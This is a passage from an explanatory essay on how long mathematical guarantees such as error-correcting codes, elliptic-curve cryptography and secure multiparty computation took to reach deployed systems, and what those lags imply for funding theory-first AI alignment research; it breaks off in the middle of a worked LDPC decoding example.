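# How long mathematical guarantees take to reach deployed systems, and what this implies for theory-first AI alignment

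## What is a mathematical guarantee, and why does its delay matter for AI alignment?

A mathematical guarantee is a proved statement about how a system will behave, where an engineer might otherwise rely on tests. Everyday technology uses several such guarantees. Coding theory, the mathematics of correcting transmission errors, lets a phone recover a clear signal from a noisy radio link. Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank that have never shared a secret establish one over an open line. Less familiar examples include zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it; homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it; and differential privacy, which limits what published statistics reveal about any one person.

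All five started as mathematics, and years or decades passed before ordinary people relied on them. The delay matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because some of its researchers hope to prove things about AI in much the same way. If their theorems take as long to reach deployed systems as the older ones did, they may arrive too late to be useful.

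### Promise, model and proof

A guarantee has three parts: a definition of what the designer promises, a model of the world or of the attacker, and a proof that the system keeps the promise within that model. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* combines the first two by defining a scheme as secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The break is what the designer promises to prevent, and the adversary's power is part of the model.

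Writing the definition is hard. Katz and Lindell have often asked students when an encryption scheme should count as secure. A common first answer is that nobody can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. A second attempt requires that nobody can recover the whole message. A scheme that exposes 90% of the text still passes, and in an employment contract, which is mostly boilerplate, the exposed part may well include the salary. Forbidding the attacker to learn any single character is better, but still allows a scheme that reveals whether the salary is above or below $100,000. The definition Katz and Lindell settle on rules out computing any function of the message from its encrypted form. A mathematician could correctly prove that a scheme meets any of the rejected definitions, and the scheme could still reveal what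 its users need to hide.

The model can fail too, even when the definition and proof are sound. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that researchers had proved secure and engineers then put on smart cards. An attacker could work out the key by measuring how a card's power consumption fluctuated during encryption. The proof was correct, but the model only considered attackers who see messages, not those who also measure power. Katz and Lindell point out that the same scheme may still be safe on a machine whose power supply nobody can monitor, and that a designer can extend the model to cover power measurements. They add that without a definition, it would not even be clear what had gone wrong.

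No theorem can establish that a model fits the world. When Alan Turing defined computation mathematically, he had to persuade readers that his definition covered everything they would naturally call computing, and he admitted that his arguments were fundamentally appeals to intuition. Cryptographers similarly check that a new definition agrees with intuition and with older definitions, and that it excludes the attacks they already know. Then they wait while other people look for flaws in it. Some of the delay between a theorem and its use is therefore time in which people gain confidence in the definition, so not all of it is wasted.

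This way of working is fairly recent in cryptography. Previously, the main reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried to break it and failed. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, writes that the new approach emerged suddenly in 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy, gave an encryption method and proved that it met the definition. Rogaway concedes that this simplifies the history, and Katz and Lindell credit Claude Shannon with the first rigorous treatment of secrecy.

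### Three kinds of promise

Error correction protects messages from random noise rather than from a deliberate attacker. The engineer assumes a statistical description of the noise, for instance that each transmitted bit flips independently with some small probability. The engineer then proves that the receiver will almost always recover the message if the sender transmits below the channel capacity, the highest rate at which this is possible. If the real noise comes in long bursts, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply, because the bit flips are not independent.

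An encryption scheme must withstand an intelligent attacker who will look for whatever the designer overlooked. Cryptographers therefore make assumptions about the attacker's abilities but not about the attacker's strategy. In most modern schemes, the guarantee also depends on the belief that the attacker cannot feasibly carry out certain computations.

Published statistics must reveal some information to be useful. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the published output. The privacy-loss parameter, ε, sets this limit, and smaller values are stricter. In its basic form, the guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But someone has to choose ε, and with a large enough value, the proof remains valid but guarantees very little protection.

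The term "deployed guarantee" is useful because of that last possibility. It means a property that someone has proved in a mathematical model and that people rely on in a working system, at the parameters actually set.

### Hardness assumptions and security reductions

Why should secrecy need an unproved belief at all? Rogaway's example of a pseudorandom generator shows why. This is a procedure G that stretches a short random string of n bits, the seed, into a longer string of N bits that ought to look random. To measure how well it does, give a test program D strings that come either from G or from a truly random source, and let D output 1 when it judges that they came from G. The program's advantage is

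Pr[D outputs 1 on strings from G] − Pr[D outputs 1 on random strings].

The advantage measures how well D distinguishes the generator's output from random bits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For example, if a generator turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros, a program that checks for 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1.

But for every generator, some program can tell its output from truly random strings. D can try all 2ⁿ seeds and check whether any of them produces the string it was given, which gives it an advantage of at least one half. With a 128-bit seed this takes about 3 × 10³⁸ trials, so nobody will ever do it. The designer can only promise safety against attackers with feasible amounts of computing, and must believe that no shortcut reduces the number of trials. A belief that a certain computation is infeasible is called a hardness assumption.

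Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use the analogy of a Sudoku, which can take an hour to fill in but only seconds to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in late November 2026, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Until someone proves at least that, cryptographers have to rely on unproven assumptions to show that most of their schemes are secure.

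A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem that cryptographers assume to be hard. In one simple cipher, the sender and receiver share a seed, which they use only once. They stretch it into a long string with G and flip the bits of the message wherever the string has a 1. Suppose an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, picked by coin toss, and guesses which it was. If the long string were truly random, the encrypted text would be random too, and the attacker would have exactly a 50% chance of being right.

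Suppose some attacker does better than chance against the real cipher, guessing correctly with probability ½ + δ. We can use this attacker to build a test of the generator. The test takes a string of unknown origin, uses it to encrypt one of the attacker's two messages, chosen by coin toss, and outputs 1 if the attacker guesses correctly. It outputs 1 with probability ½ + δ on strings from G and ½ on random strings, so its advantage is δ. If no feasible program has an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰ against G, then no feasible attacker can beat coin-tossing against the cipher by more than 2⁻⁴⁰.

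Some doubt remains after the reduction, but it is now about the generator instead of the cipher. Katz and Lindell argue that this is better than simply assuming the cipher is secure, because more people have had a chance to refute a simple, old assumption than a complicated new one. Many schemes can also share one assumption, and designers can replace it if it turns out to be false.

Assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its position. The hypothesis was that finding a setting that satisfies every rule, or establishing that none exists, takes time that grows exponentially with the number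 of switches in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation, checked with the proof-checking software Lean. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in his post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic relative of that conjecture. These are personal odds, but they illustrate that experts can be less than certain of a hardness assumption.

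The refutation broke no cipher in common use. Then, on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Replacing an assumption is slow in deployed systems, even when it is easy on paper. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

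### From a stated problem to majority use

Six milestones mark the way from an idea to ordinary use, and they call for quite different kinds of work.

1. *Problem stated.* Somebody turns a practical wish into a question exact enough to have an answer. The work is conceptual, and the students' attempts to define secure encryption give some idea of how it goes wrong.
2. *Theorem proved.* A mathematician shows that the promise can hold in the model, sometimes by way of a method that no machine could run in a reasonable time, or without giving a method at all.
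3. *Efficient construction.* Algorithm designers find a version that people can afford. They have to bring down the overhead, which is how many times more computation, data or delay the protected system needs than an unprotected one.
4. *Standard published.* A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fixes one exact version so that products from different makers work together. This is committee work on formats and parameters, and outsiders usually get a chance to attack the candidates.
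5. *First product.* Engineers write the code, deal with whatever the model left out (the power meter, for example), and find someone willing to use the result.
6. *Majority use.* Most of the systems that could have the protection now have it. Little mathematics remains by this time. Basu and Sabin heard from experts that many organisations do not know which cryptographic algorithms they are running, and that an upgrade can mean physically replacing equipment.

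A lag is the number of years between two of these milestones, and it means little unless we specify which two. Milestones can also arrive together or in a different order. For example, Goldwasser and Micali supplied a definition and a theorem together, and a company may sell a product before any committee has agreed on a standard.

The step from theorem to efficient construction depends partly on what theorists choose to prove. According to Rogaway, early cryptographic definitions were all asymptotic. They described what happens as keys grow without limit, but gave no figure for any particular length. This put off practitioners, who have to pick a length, as did the slowness of the early schemes. The two groups went to separate conferences and ignored each other. Rogaway blames asymptotics for only part of the gap, but he and Mihir Bellare replaced them with explicit numbers like the δ above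 because they wanted theory that practitioners could use. Rogaway is describing his own programme, so one may discount his account a little.

### Theory-first alignment and the question of timing

Theory-first alignment research seeks a mathematical account of safe AI behaviour before, or in place of, methods tuned on current models. A tuned method might train a model on human ratings of its answers and then test it for bad behaviour. Tests can miss failures, just as a cipher can appear to work perfectly until an able attacker turns up. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, asks for alignment proofs that apply to real systems and not just to idealised versions of them.

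A theory of this kind would need the same three parts as any other guarantee: a definition of acceptable behaviour, a model of the AI system and the situations it will meet, and a proof. It would then have to be applied in deployed systems. If that takes decades and powerful AI arrives sooner, people deciding where to commit money or a career have to judge whether the research is worth funding now.

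How much sooner is uncertain. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* uses full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 as its short scenario, and suggests that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. People also disagree about how much an unfinished theory would be worth at that point. The opening post of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI systems doing research could complete what humans leave unfinished. One reply guesses, without any calculation, that short timelines make such work less useful by roughly a factor of ten.

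Past lags are also evidence because they can form a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Someone planning a new kitchen can add up the time for each task, or can ask how long the last twenty kitchens on the street took. The second estimate depends a good deal on which kitchens are included, and it will be too optimistic if it omits jobs that the owners abandoned halfway. For theory-first alignment, the obvious candidates are the five bodies of mathematics discussed in this section, from coding theory to differential privacy, along with mathematical programmes that aimed at the same kind of use and never achieved it. The failed programmes are harder to find because they left fewer traces.

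## When does the clock start and when does it stop?

Evidence that smoking causes illness eventually led Britain to ban tobacco advertising. *How long does biomedical research take* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) puts the lag from that evidence at 26 years to the ban on television advertising and 54 years to the wider ban. Both figures are valid, and they differ only in which ban they count as the endpoint. Measured lags in mathematics depend just as much on the choice of endpoint, as the history of elliptic-curve cryptography shows.

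### Elliptic curves: 8 years or 38?

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a form of public-key cryptography that adapts a method Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. It replaces their arithmetic on ordinary numbers with arithmetic on the points of a curve such as y² = x³ + ax + b, whose coordinates come from a finite set. A simple rule adds any two points to give a third. Alice and Bob start from the same public point G. Alice picks a secret number a, adds together that many copies of G, and sends Bob the result, aG. Bob picks his own secret number b and sends Alice bG. Each then multiplies the point they receive by their own secret number, and both get abG, which is their shared secret.

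An eavesdropper sees aG and bG, and the only known way to compute abG from them is to find a or b. On a well-chosen curve with n points, the best known attack takes about √n steps, so a curve with 2²⁵⁶ points takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Faster attacks exist against the older methods, which therefore need longer keys. Nobody has proved that elliptic curves are safe from similar attacks, so the scheme's security rests on a hardness assumption.

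Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed elliptic curve cryptography in 1985. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008) recounts what happened next from the perspective of participants with a side to defend. Most cryptographers were friendly to the idea at first. Then in 1991 they learned that the curves most popular in textbook examples were much easier to attack than others. Meanwhile, three professors at the University of Waterloo had founded a company, now called Certicom, to sell the method. This brought them into conflict with RSA Data Security, the dominant firm in public-key cryptography. In 1997 RSA warned on its website that elliptic curves put customer data at "far too great a risk". Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA system, compared evaluating the security of elliptic curves to evaluating "some recently discovered Chaldean poetry".

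The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped settle doubts about the security of elliptic-curve cryptography. At a standards meeting in December 1995, while RSA's representatives were questioning the method, an NSA representative left to make a phone call and returned to announce that the agency considered it secure enough for all US government communications. Standards bodies approved the elliptic-curve signature scheme in 1999 and 2000.

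Even these dates depend on which document counts as the standard. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice* (Bos, Halderman and colleagues, 2013) dates the first standards document, from Certicom, to 2000 and standardisation by NIST to 2006. Web browsers needed a further specification for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography (ECC) Cipher Suites for Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Blake-Wilson, Bolyard and colleagues, 2006) supplied it, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) classed that document as only informational. Its replacement (Nir and Pegourie-Gonnard, 2018) was on the IETF's standards track. If only standards-track documents count, the web standard arrived after most of the web was already using elliptic curve cryptography.

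In October 2013, Bos and colleagues scanned the internet and found that 2.2 million of 30.2 million web servers, or 7.2%, supported elliptic-curve key exchange. *In Search Of CurveSwap* (Valenta, 2018) found support on 28.8 million of 41.0 million, about 70%, so the share passed half sometime between the two scans. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias and colleagues, 2018) counted connections instead, using traffic from North American universities and research institutions. Elliptic-curve exchange overtook RSA there in the summer of 2014 and accounted for the vast majority of connections by 2018. Busy sites count for more in this measure than in a scan, which weights every server equally.

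When the clock stops also depends on whose use we count. Bitcoin has used elliptic-curve signatures since it began in 2009, so adoption among its users was universal from the start, 24 years after elliptic-curve cryptography was proposed.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| TLS specification, 2006 | Overtakes RSA in web connections, 2014 | 8 years |
| Proposal, 1985 | First standard, 1999 | 14 years |
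| First standard, 1999 | Overtakes RSA in web connections, 2014 | 15 years |
| Proposal, 1985 | TLS specification, 2006 | 21 years |
| Proposal, 1985 | Overtakes RSA in web connections, 2014 | 29 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's paper, 1976 | Overtakes RSA in web connections, 2014 | 38 years |

The longest lag is nearly five times the shortest. The 29-year lag is the relevant one for someone with a new idea, and the 8-year lag for someone with a finished specification. Koblitz and colleagues prefer a figure of 16 years, which measures how long cryptographers took to accept the method. Browsers still had no specification for it at the end of that period.

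One could also ask how long the guarantee lasted after it reached users. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes discuss the NSA's August 2015 statement on the need for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which elliptic curves cannot do. The statement came about a year after elliptic curves had overtaken RSA on the web.

### Does one auction count as deployment?

In 1982 Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing their wealth. Secure multiparty computation generalizes the answer by letting several parties compute a result from their private inputs while learning nothing beyond the result. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved that this is possible for any computation, under suitable assumptions.

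The simplest case is computing a sum. A farmer with the number 7 splits it into three random-looking numbers that add up to 7, say 12, −9 and 4, and sends one to each of three servers. Every other farmer does the same. Each server adds up the pieces it receives and publishes the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to the sum of all the farmers' numbers, without any server having held any farmer's number. Auctions require comparing numbers, which takes more elaborate protocols.

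Danish farmers used such a system in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. *Secure MPC goes live* describes this as the first large-scale practical application of the technique. Buyers and sellers submitted encrypted bids, and three servers worked out the price at which supply met demand. ERCIM News' *Trading sugar beet quotas* reports that there were 1,200 bidders, the computation took about thirty minutes, and around 25,000 tons were involved. The sugar company Danisco, the organisation DKS and the research project SIMAP shared the role of auctioneer, so nobody had to trust any one of them with the bids.

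The auction required much more than the theorem. Damgård and Nielsen (2007) write in *Multiparty Computation Goes Live* that SIMAP was developing a programming language, a compiler, and new protocols fast enough for the whole-number arithmetic that practical applications need. They expected the market to open in 2007.

The auction handled real bids, and leaking them would have done real harm. Talviste's survey of practical applications of multiparty computation likewise includes systems that have worked on real data and leaves out prototypes and simulations. By that test, the auction was a deployed guarantee and a first product, 26 years after Yao's question. It does not show that the technology was mature, because the researchers wrote the software and helped to run the auction themselves, which makes it little evidence that anyone else could have used the technique.

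Secure multiparty computation was nowhere near majority use by 2026, and it is unclear what the majority should be measured against. It could be all auctions, or all calculations for which people now hand private data to a trusted third party. Either way, the lag from Yao's question to majority use had passed 44 years and was still growing. A case like this, where we know only that the lag exceeds some number, is called censored.

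| Milestone | Elliptic-curve cryptography | Secure multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1985 (1976 for key agreement in general) | 1982 |
| Theorem proved | 1985 for the method; its hardness is still an assumption | 1987, for any computation |
| Efficient construction | 1985 | About 2007, for the auction |
| Standard published | 1999 | None before the auction |
| First product | By the late 1990s | 2008 |
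| Majority use | About 2014, on the web | Not reached by 2026 |

### Seventeen years, measured several ways

Writers on medical research often say that it takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few of them comparable. Three estimated the lag at 17 years, but in different ways.

Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to use in practice by adding the results of separate studies, each covering one stage. One of those studies reported a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for it would put the total between 17 and 23 years. Jonathan Grant and colleagues started from five advances in the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of papers. Those papers spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding, and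 17 for each of the other three advances. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale and gave 17 years as the upper limit.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may come from the records. Citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can find. Researchers who look further back can get very different answers. The review includes a figure of 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Nevertheless, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* notes that the 17-year average has become a common citation in policy debates.

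Estimates of the lag affect funding decisions. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research were worth a 9% annual return, assuming a 17-year lag. The return would be 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

Software also has a 17-year estimate. Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, examined technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification). Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that they started the clock when someone formulated the concept and stopped it when the technology was ready to be popularised. The average was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. They treated popularisation as a later phase, with thresholds at 40% and 70% of the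 software community. If the first standard marks readiness, elliptic curves took 14 years, which is within that range, but reaching a majority of the web took another 15.

Pfleeger complains that the study mixed specific products with broad ideas, and that the percentage of all developers using a tool means little when the tool suits only some of them. Measuring the adoption of multiparty computation raises the same problem, because nobody has settled who its potential users are.

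Other studies stop the clock at events that are easier to date. In a 2017 study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked research papers to later patents through chains of citations, so their clock runs from publication to patent. But a patent can come long before widespread use. The NSA licensed 26 of Certicom's patents on elliptic-curve cryptography in 2003, eleven years before the method overtook RSA on the web. The US National Academies' charts stop much later, running from early research in universities and companies to information-technology industries with a billion dollars in sales.

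The start date can move too. *How long do we wait for new inventions*, by Marcellus, summarises a study of 190 inventions in which Brian Potter looked at when a working example could first have been built, even if nobody had yet thought of a use for it. Number theorists already knew about elliptic curves in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published their paper, so on Potter's definition the clock for elliptic-curve cryptography could start then instead of in 1985.

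### The schemes that never arrived

Suppose that mathematicians publish five schemes. Three reach users, after 8, 14 and 25 years. The other two still haven't when somebody counts, 30 and 40 years after publication. If the counter drops those two because they have no lag to record, the median of the remaining three is 14 years. With all five in order (8, 14, 25, more than 30, more than 40), the median is 25 years, whatever the last two lags turn out to be. The average is 15.7 years for the three successes and at least 23.4 for all five, but we can't calculate the second figure exactly without the two missing lags.

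Recent schemes make this harder. Suppose the fifth scheme has been waiting for only 10 years instead of 40. It might reach users next year or never, so we no longer know where it belongs in the order. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each scheme only for as long as someone has been able to watch it:

- At 8 years, one of the five schemes reaches users, so the share still waiting is 4/5.
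- At 10 years, the youngest scheme drops out of the calculation, which leaves three.
- At 14 years, one of those three reaches users, and the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.
- At 25 years, one of the last two does, and the share falls to 27%.

The share first drops below half at 25 years, so the estimated median is again 25. The estimate assumes that the youngest scheme has the same prospects as the others that waited at least as long. If someone has already broken that scheme, it is no longer waiting, and the estimate will be too optimistic.

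No formula can correct for schemes that the person counting has never heard of. Studies that work backwards are prone to survivorship bias, the error of judging from successes alone because the failures left no record. Comroe and Dripps, two of the researchers in Morris and colleagues' review, began with the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and looked for the research behind them. Research that led to no advance could not have entered their sample. The National Academies' charts have the same limitation because they begin with existing industries.

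Stern and Simes avoided it by working forwards. They took studies that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981, and checked in 1992 which had led to publications. The time from approval to publication had a range whose upper end was 5.7 years for studies with positive results. For studies with negative or inconclusive results, the upper end was infinite because so many were still unpublished.

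Cryptography also has missing cases. In the late 1970s researchers proposed public-key systems based on the knapsack problem (choosing items from a list so that their weights add up to a given total), and others broke them within a few years. In 1989 Koblitz proposed using more complicated curves than elliptic ones, expecting them to be at least as hard to attack. Five years later Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang found a much faster attack on the most complicated of them. Someone who collects past lags by looking at what browsers use today will find elliptic curves, but not the knapsack systems or the more complicated curves. Measuring how often promising schemes reach users requires starting from the old conference proceedings, which list the failures as well as the successes.

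## Why did it take fifty years to approach Shannon's limit?

The neglect of low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes is a large part of why it took so long to approach the limit that Claude Shannon of Bell Labs established in 1948. Robert Gallager invented these error-correcting codes, which come extremely close to the limit, for his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, but hardly anyone used them for more than thirty years. In 1990 they would have looked like a failure. They now protect satellite television, Wi-Fi and the data channels of 5G phones.

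### What Shannon proved

Suppose a radio link flips each transmitted bit with probability 11%, independently of the others. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error probability falls to 3.4%. With five copies, it falls to 1.1%. Reducing it further requires more copies, so the rate, meaning the share of transmitted bits that carry the message, shrinks towards zero.

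Shannon proved that the rate does not have to shrink. At any rate below the channel capacity, C, some code makes the chance of error as small as the sender likes, provided the blocks are long enough, and no code can do so above it. For the binary symmetric channel with error probability p,

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how much uncertainty the noise adds to each bit. When p = 0.11, H(p) is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, so the capacity is about one half. Sending slightly more than two bits for each message bit is therefore enough for any degree of reliability.

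The proof works with a code chosen at random. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, the code needs 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, one for each 400-bit message, and we can choose each codeword by tossing a coin 1,000 times. The noise flips about 110 bits of a block, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to pick which ones, so roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings could plausibly have turned into the one that arrived. A wrong codeword, being random, has a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of being one of them. With 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, the chance that any wrong one is plausible is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the receiver almost always finds a single candidate. At a rate of 0.6, there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ wrong candidates. Longer blocks help because the share of flipped bits stays closer to 11%, which allows rates closer to one half.

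This calculation averages the chance of error over all random codes. If that average is tiny, at least one code must have a tiny chance of error, and nearly all do. But a random code has no pattern for a decoder to exploit, so the receiver would have to compare the incoming string with 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* (MacKay, 1999) therefore calls the proof nonconstructive.

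Peter Elias solved the encoding half of the problem in 1955 by showing that codes built from parity checks do as well on average as completely random ones. A parity check requires a certain set of bits to contain an even number of ones, and a sender can easily compute extra bits that meet such requirements. Decoding remained hard. In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (1963), Gallager imagined an engineer's response to Shannon's theorem: "Splendid, but how does one build encoders and decoders" that work for long blocks?

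### The codes engineers used in the meantime

A radio receiver measures a voltage to which noise has added a random amount, usually with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. When the noise is Gaussian, the channel's capacity is W log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second, where W is the bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A code's distance from the limit is how much more power it needs than Shannon's minimum for the same rate. Engineers express this in decibels (dB), where a power ratio of α is 10 log₁₀ α dB. A gap of 1 dB means the code needs 26% more power, and 3 dB means it needs about twice as much.

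Costello and Forney, who took part in the search, recount it in *Channel Coding* (2006). A link with no coding needs about six times the minimum power set by Shannon's limit (7.8 dB more) to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000.

Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon, designed the first codes. One of them adds three check bits to every four message bits, and the pattern of failed checks gives the position of any single wrong bit. A 31-bit version needs 0.9 dB less power than sending the message uncoded. But the check bits also lower the rate, which lowers Shannon's minimum, so the gap between the power needed and that minimum only falls to about 7.5 dB.

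Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published a much more powerful family of codes in 1960, which work on groups of bits, typically eight to a group. The version on the 1977 Voyager spacecraft added 32 groups to every 223 and could correct up to 16 wrong groups in the resulting 255. A burst of noise that ruins eight neighbouring bits damages only one or two groups, so these codes suit tapes and discs, where a flaw usually spoils many bits in a row. The 1980 compact disc standard used them. The Gaussian limit doesn't apply to a scratched disc, and on radio links Reed–Solomon codes worked best when combined with another kind of code.

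That other kind was the convolutional code, which Elias had also introduced in 1955. Its encoder computes each output bit from the current message bit and the few before it. An encoder that stores six earlier bits has 2⁶ = 64 possible states. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published a decoder that keeps only the most likely message so far for each state. When two candidate messages lead to the same state, it discards the less likely one, because nothing received later can make it the more likely of the two.

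Viterbi devised this decoding procedure to prove a theorem about error rates. Jerry Heller at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory realised that it was practical with only 64 states and would save about 6 dB of signal power. Linkabit, which Viterbi had co-founded, built a decoder that filled a rack, then put one on a chip around 1975. The remaining gap to Shannon's limit was about 3.6 dB. Better codes needed more memory, and each extra bit of memory doubled the number of states the decoder had to track.

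David Forney's concatenated codes, from 1966, apply two codes in turn. On Voyager, a convolutional code removed most of the errors, and a Reed–Solomon code corrected the bursts left by the Viterbi decoder. This combination became a NASA standard and operated 2.5 dB from Shannon's limit. Forney also proved that concatenated codes could work at any rate up to capacity, with decoding effort that grows only as a power of the block length. By a theorist's definition, efficient decoding near the limit was therefore possible in 1966. But the proof did not provide specific codes, and decoding effort that grows this way can still be far too large for practical use.

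| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| Hamming code, 31 bits | 7.5 dB | 5.6 times |
| Convolutional code, 64 states | about 3.6 dB | 2.3 times |
| NASA's concatenated code, 1977 | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| LDPC code, 2001, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

These figures are all for an error rate of one wrong bit in 100,000, except the last, which is for one in a million. Engineers had closed two-thirds of the gap in decibels by 1977, so users got most of the benefit long before anyone reached the limit.

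Many coding theorists of the time worked on algebraic codes such as Hamming's and Reed and Solomon's. They tried to make every pair of codewords differ in as many places as possible, which turned out to be the wrong target. Their decoders also usually rounded each voltage to a 0 or a 1 before correcting errors, which loses 2 to 3 dB. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous for declaring coding dead. Irwin Jacobs of Linkabit held up an integrated circuit and replied that it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men had a point, because algebraic coding had reached diminishing returns, and by 2006 circuits were about a million times faster than in 1971.

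### Turbo codes

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. A turbo code uses two small convolutional encoders, one for the message and one for a shuffled copy of it. The receiver has a decoder for each. The first decoder estimates the probability that each message bit is a 1, and passes the second decoder only the part of that estimate it does not already have. The second does the same, and the two alternate until their estimates settle.

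Turbo codes with blocks of about 65,000 bits came within 0.7 dB of the limit and took about as much work to decode as NASA's concatenated code. Costello and Forney recall that a common reaction was "It can't be true; they must have made a 3 dB error". Muriel Médard of MIT told MIT News that people nearly laughed the speakers out of the room, partly because they came from electronics and not from coding theory. The speakers had found the codes largely by trial and error and could not fully explain why they worked. Other laboratories confirmed the results within a year.

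Turbo codes then reached the public quickly. Standards committees wrote them into both main 3G systems, UMTS and CDMA2000, by about 2000. A commercial 3G network opened in Japan in 2001, eight years after the Geneva talk. It probably helped that the committees were designing new systems and did not have to replace the coding in existing phones.

### How LDPC codes work

Gallager told MIT News that he first asked what a good decoding algorithm would look like, and then looked for codes that suited it. Gallager (1962), in a paper also called *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, gives an example with 20 bits and 15 parity checks. Each check covers four bits, and each bit belongs to three checks. We can write the code as a table with a row for each check, a column for each bit, and a 1 wherever the check covers the bit. Only 60 of the 300 entries are ones. In a 10,000-bit code with the same pattern,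 only one entry in 2,500 would be a 1. Mathematicians call a table with so few ones sparse, or low-density.

Gallager's simpler decoder flips any bit that belongs to too many failed checks. If the first bit of the 20 is wrong, all three of its checks fail, while every other bit belongs to at most one failed check. The decoder flips the first bit, and all the checks pass.

His better decoder works with probabilities. For example, a toy code might have five bits, a to e, and two checks: a, b and c must contain an even number of ones, and so must c, d and e. The sender transmits 10110. From the voltages, the receiver estimates that the bits are 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Noise has pushed the estimates for c and d just below 0.5. A decoder that first rounded each probability to 0 or 1 would start from 10000, and the nearest valid words, 00000 and 11000, are both wrong.

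In the first round, the decoder works out what each check implies about each of its bits. By the first check, c is 1 if exactly one of a and b is, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the second, c is 1 if exactly one of d and e is, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The decoder combines these figures with the original 0.4 by multiplying the odds:

(0.4/0.6) × (0.82/0.18) × (0.42/0.58) ≈ 2.2.

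Odds of 2.2 to 1 are a probability of 0.69, so the estimate for c now favors the correct value. Bit d belongs only to the second check. The decoder still uses the old value of 0.4 for c when it updates d, and the estimate for d moves further in the wrong direction, to 0.33.

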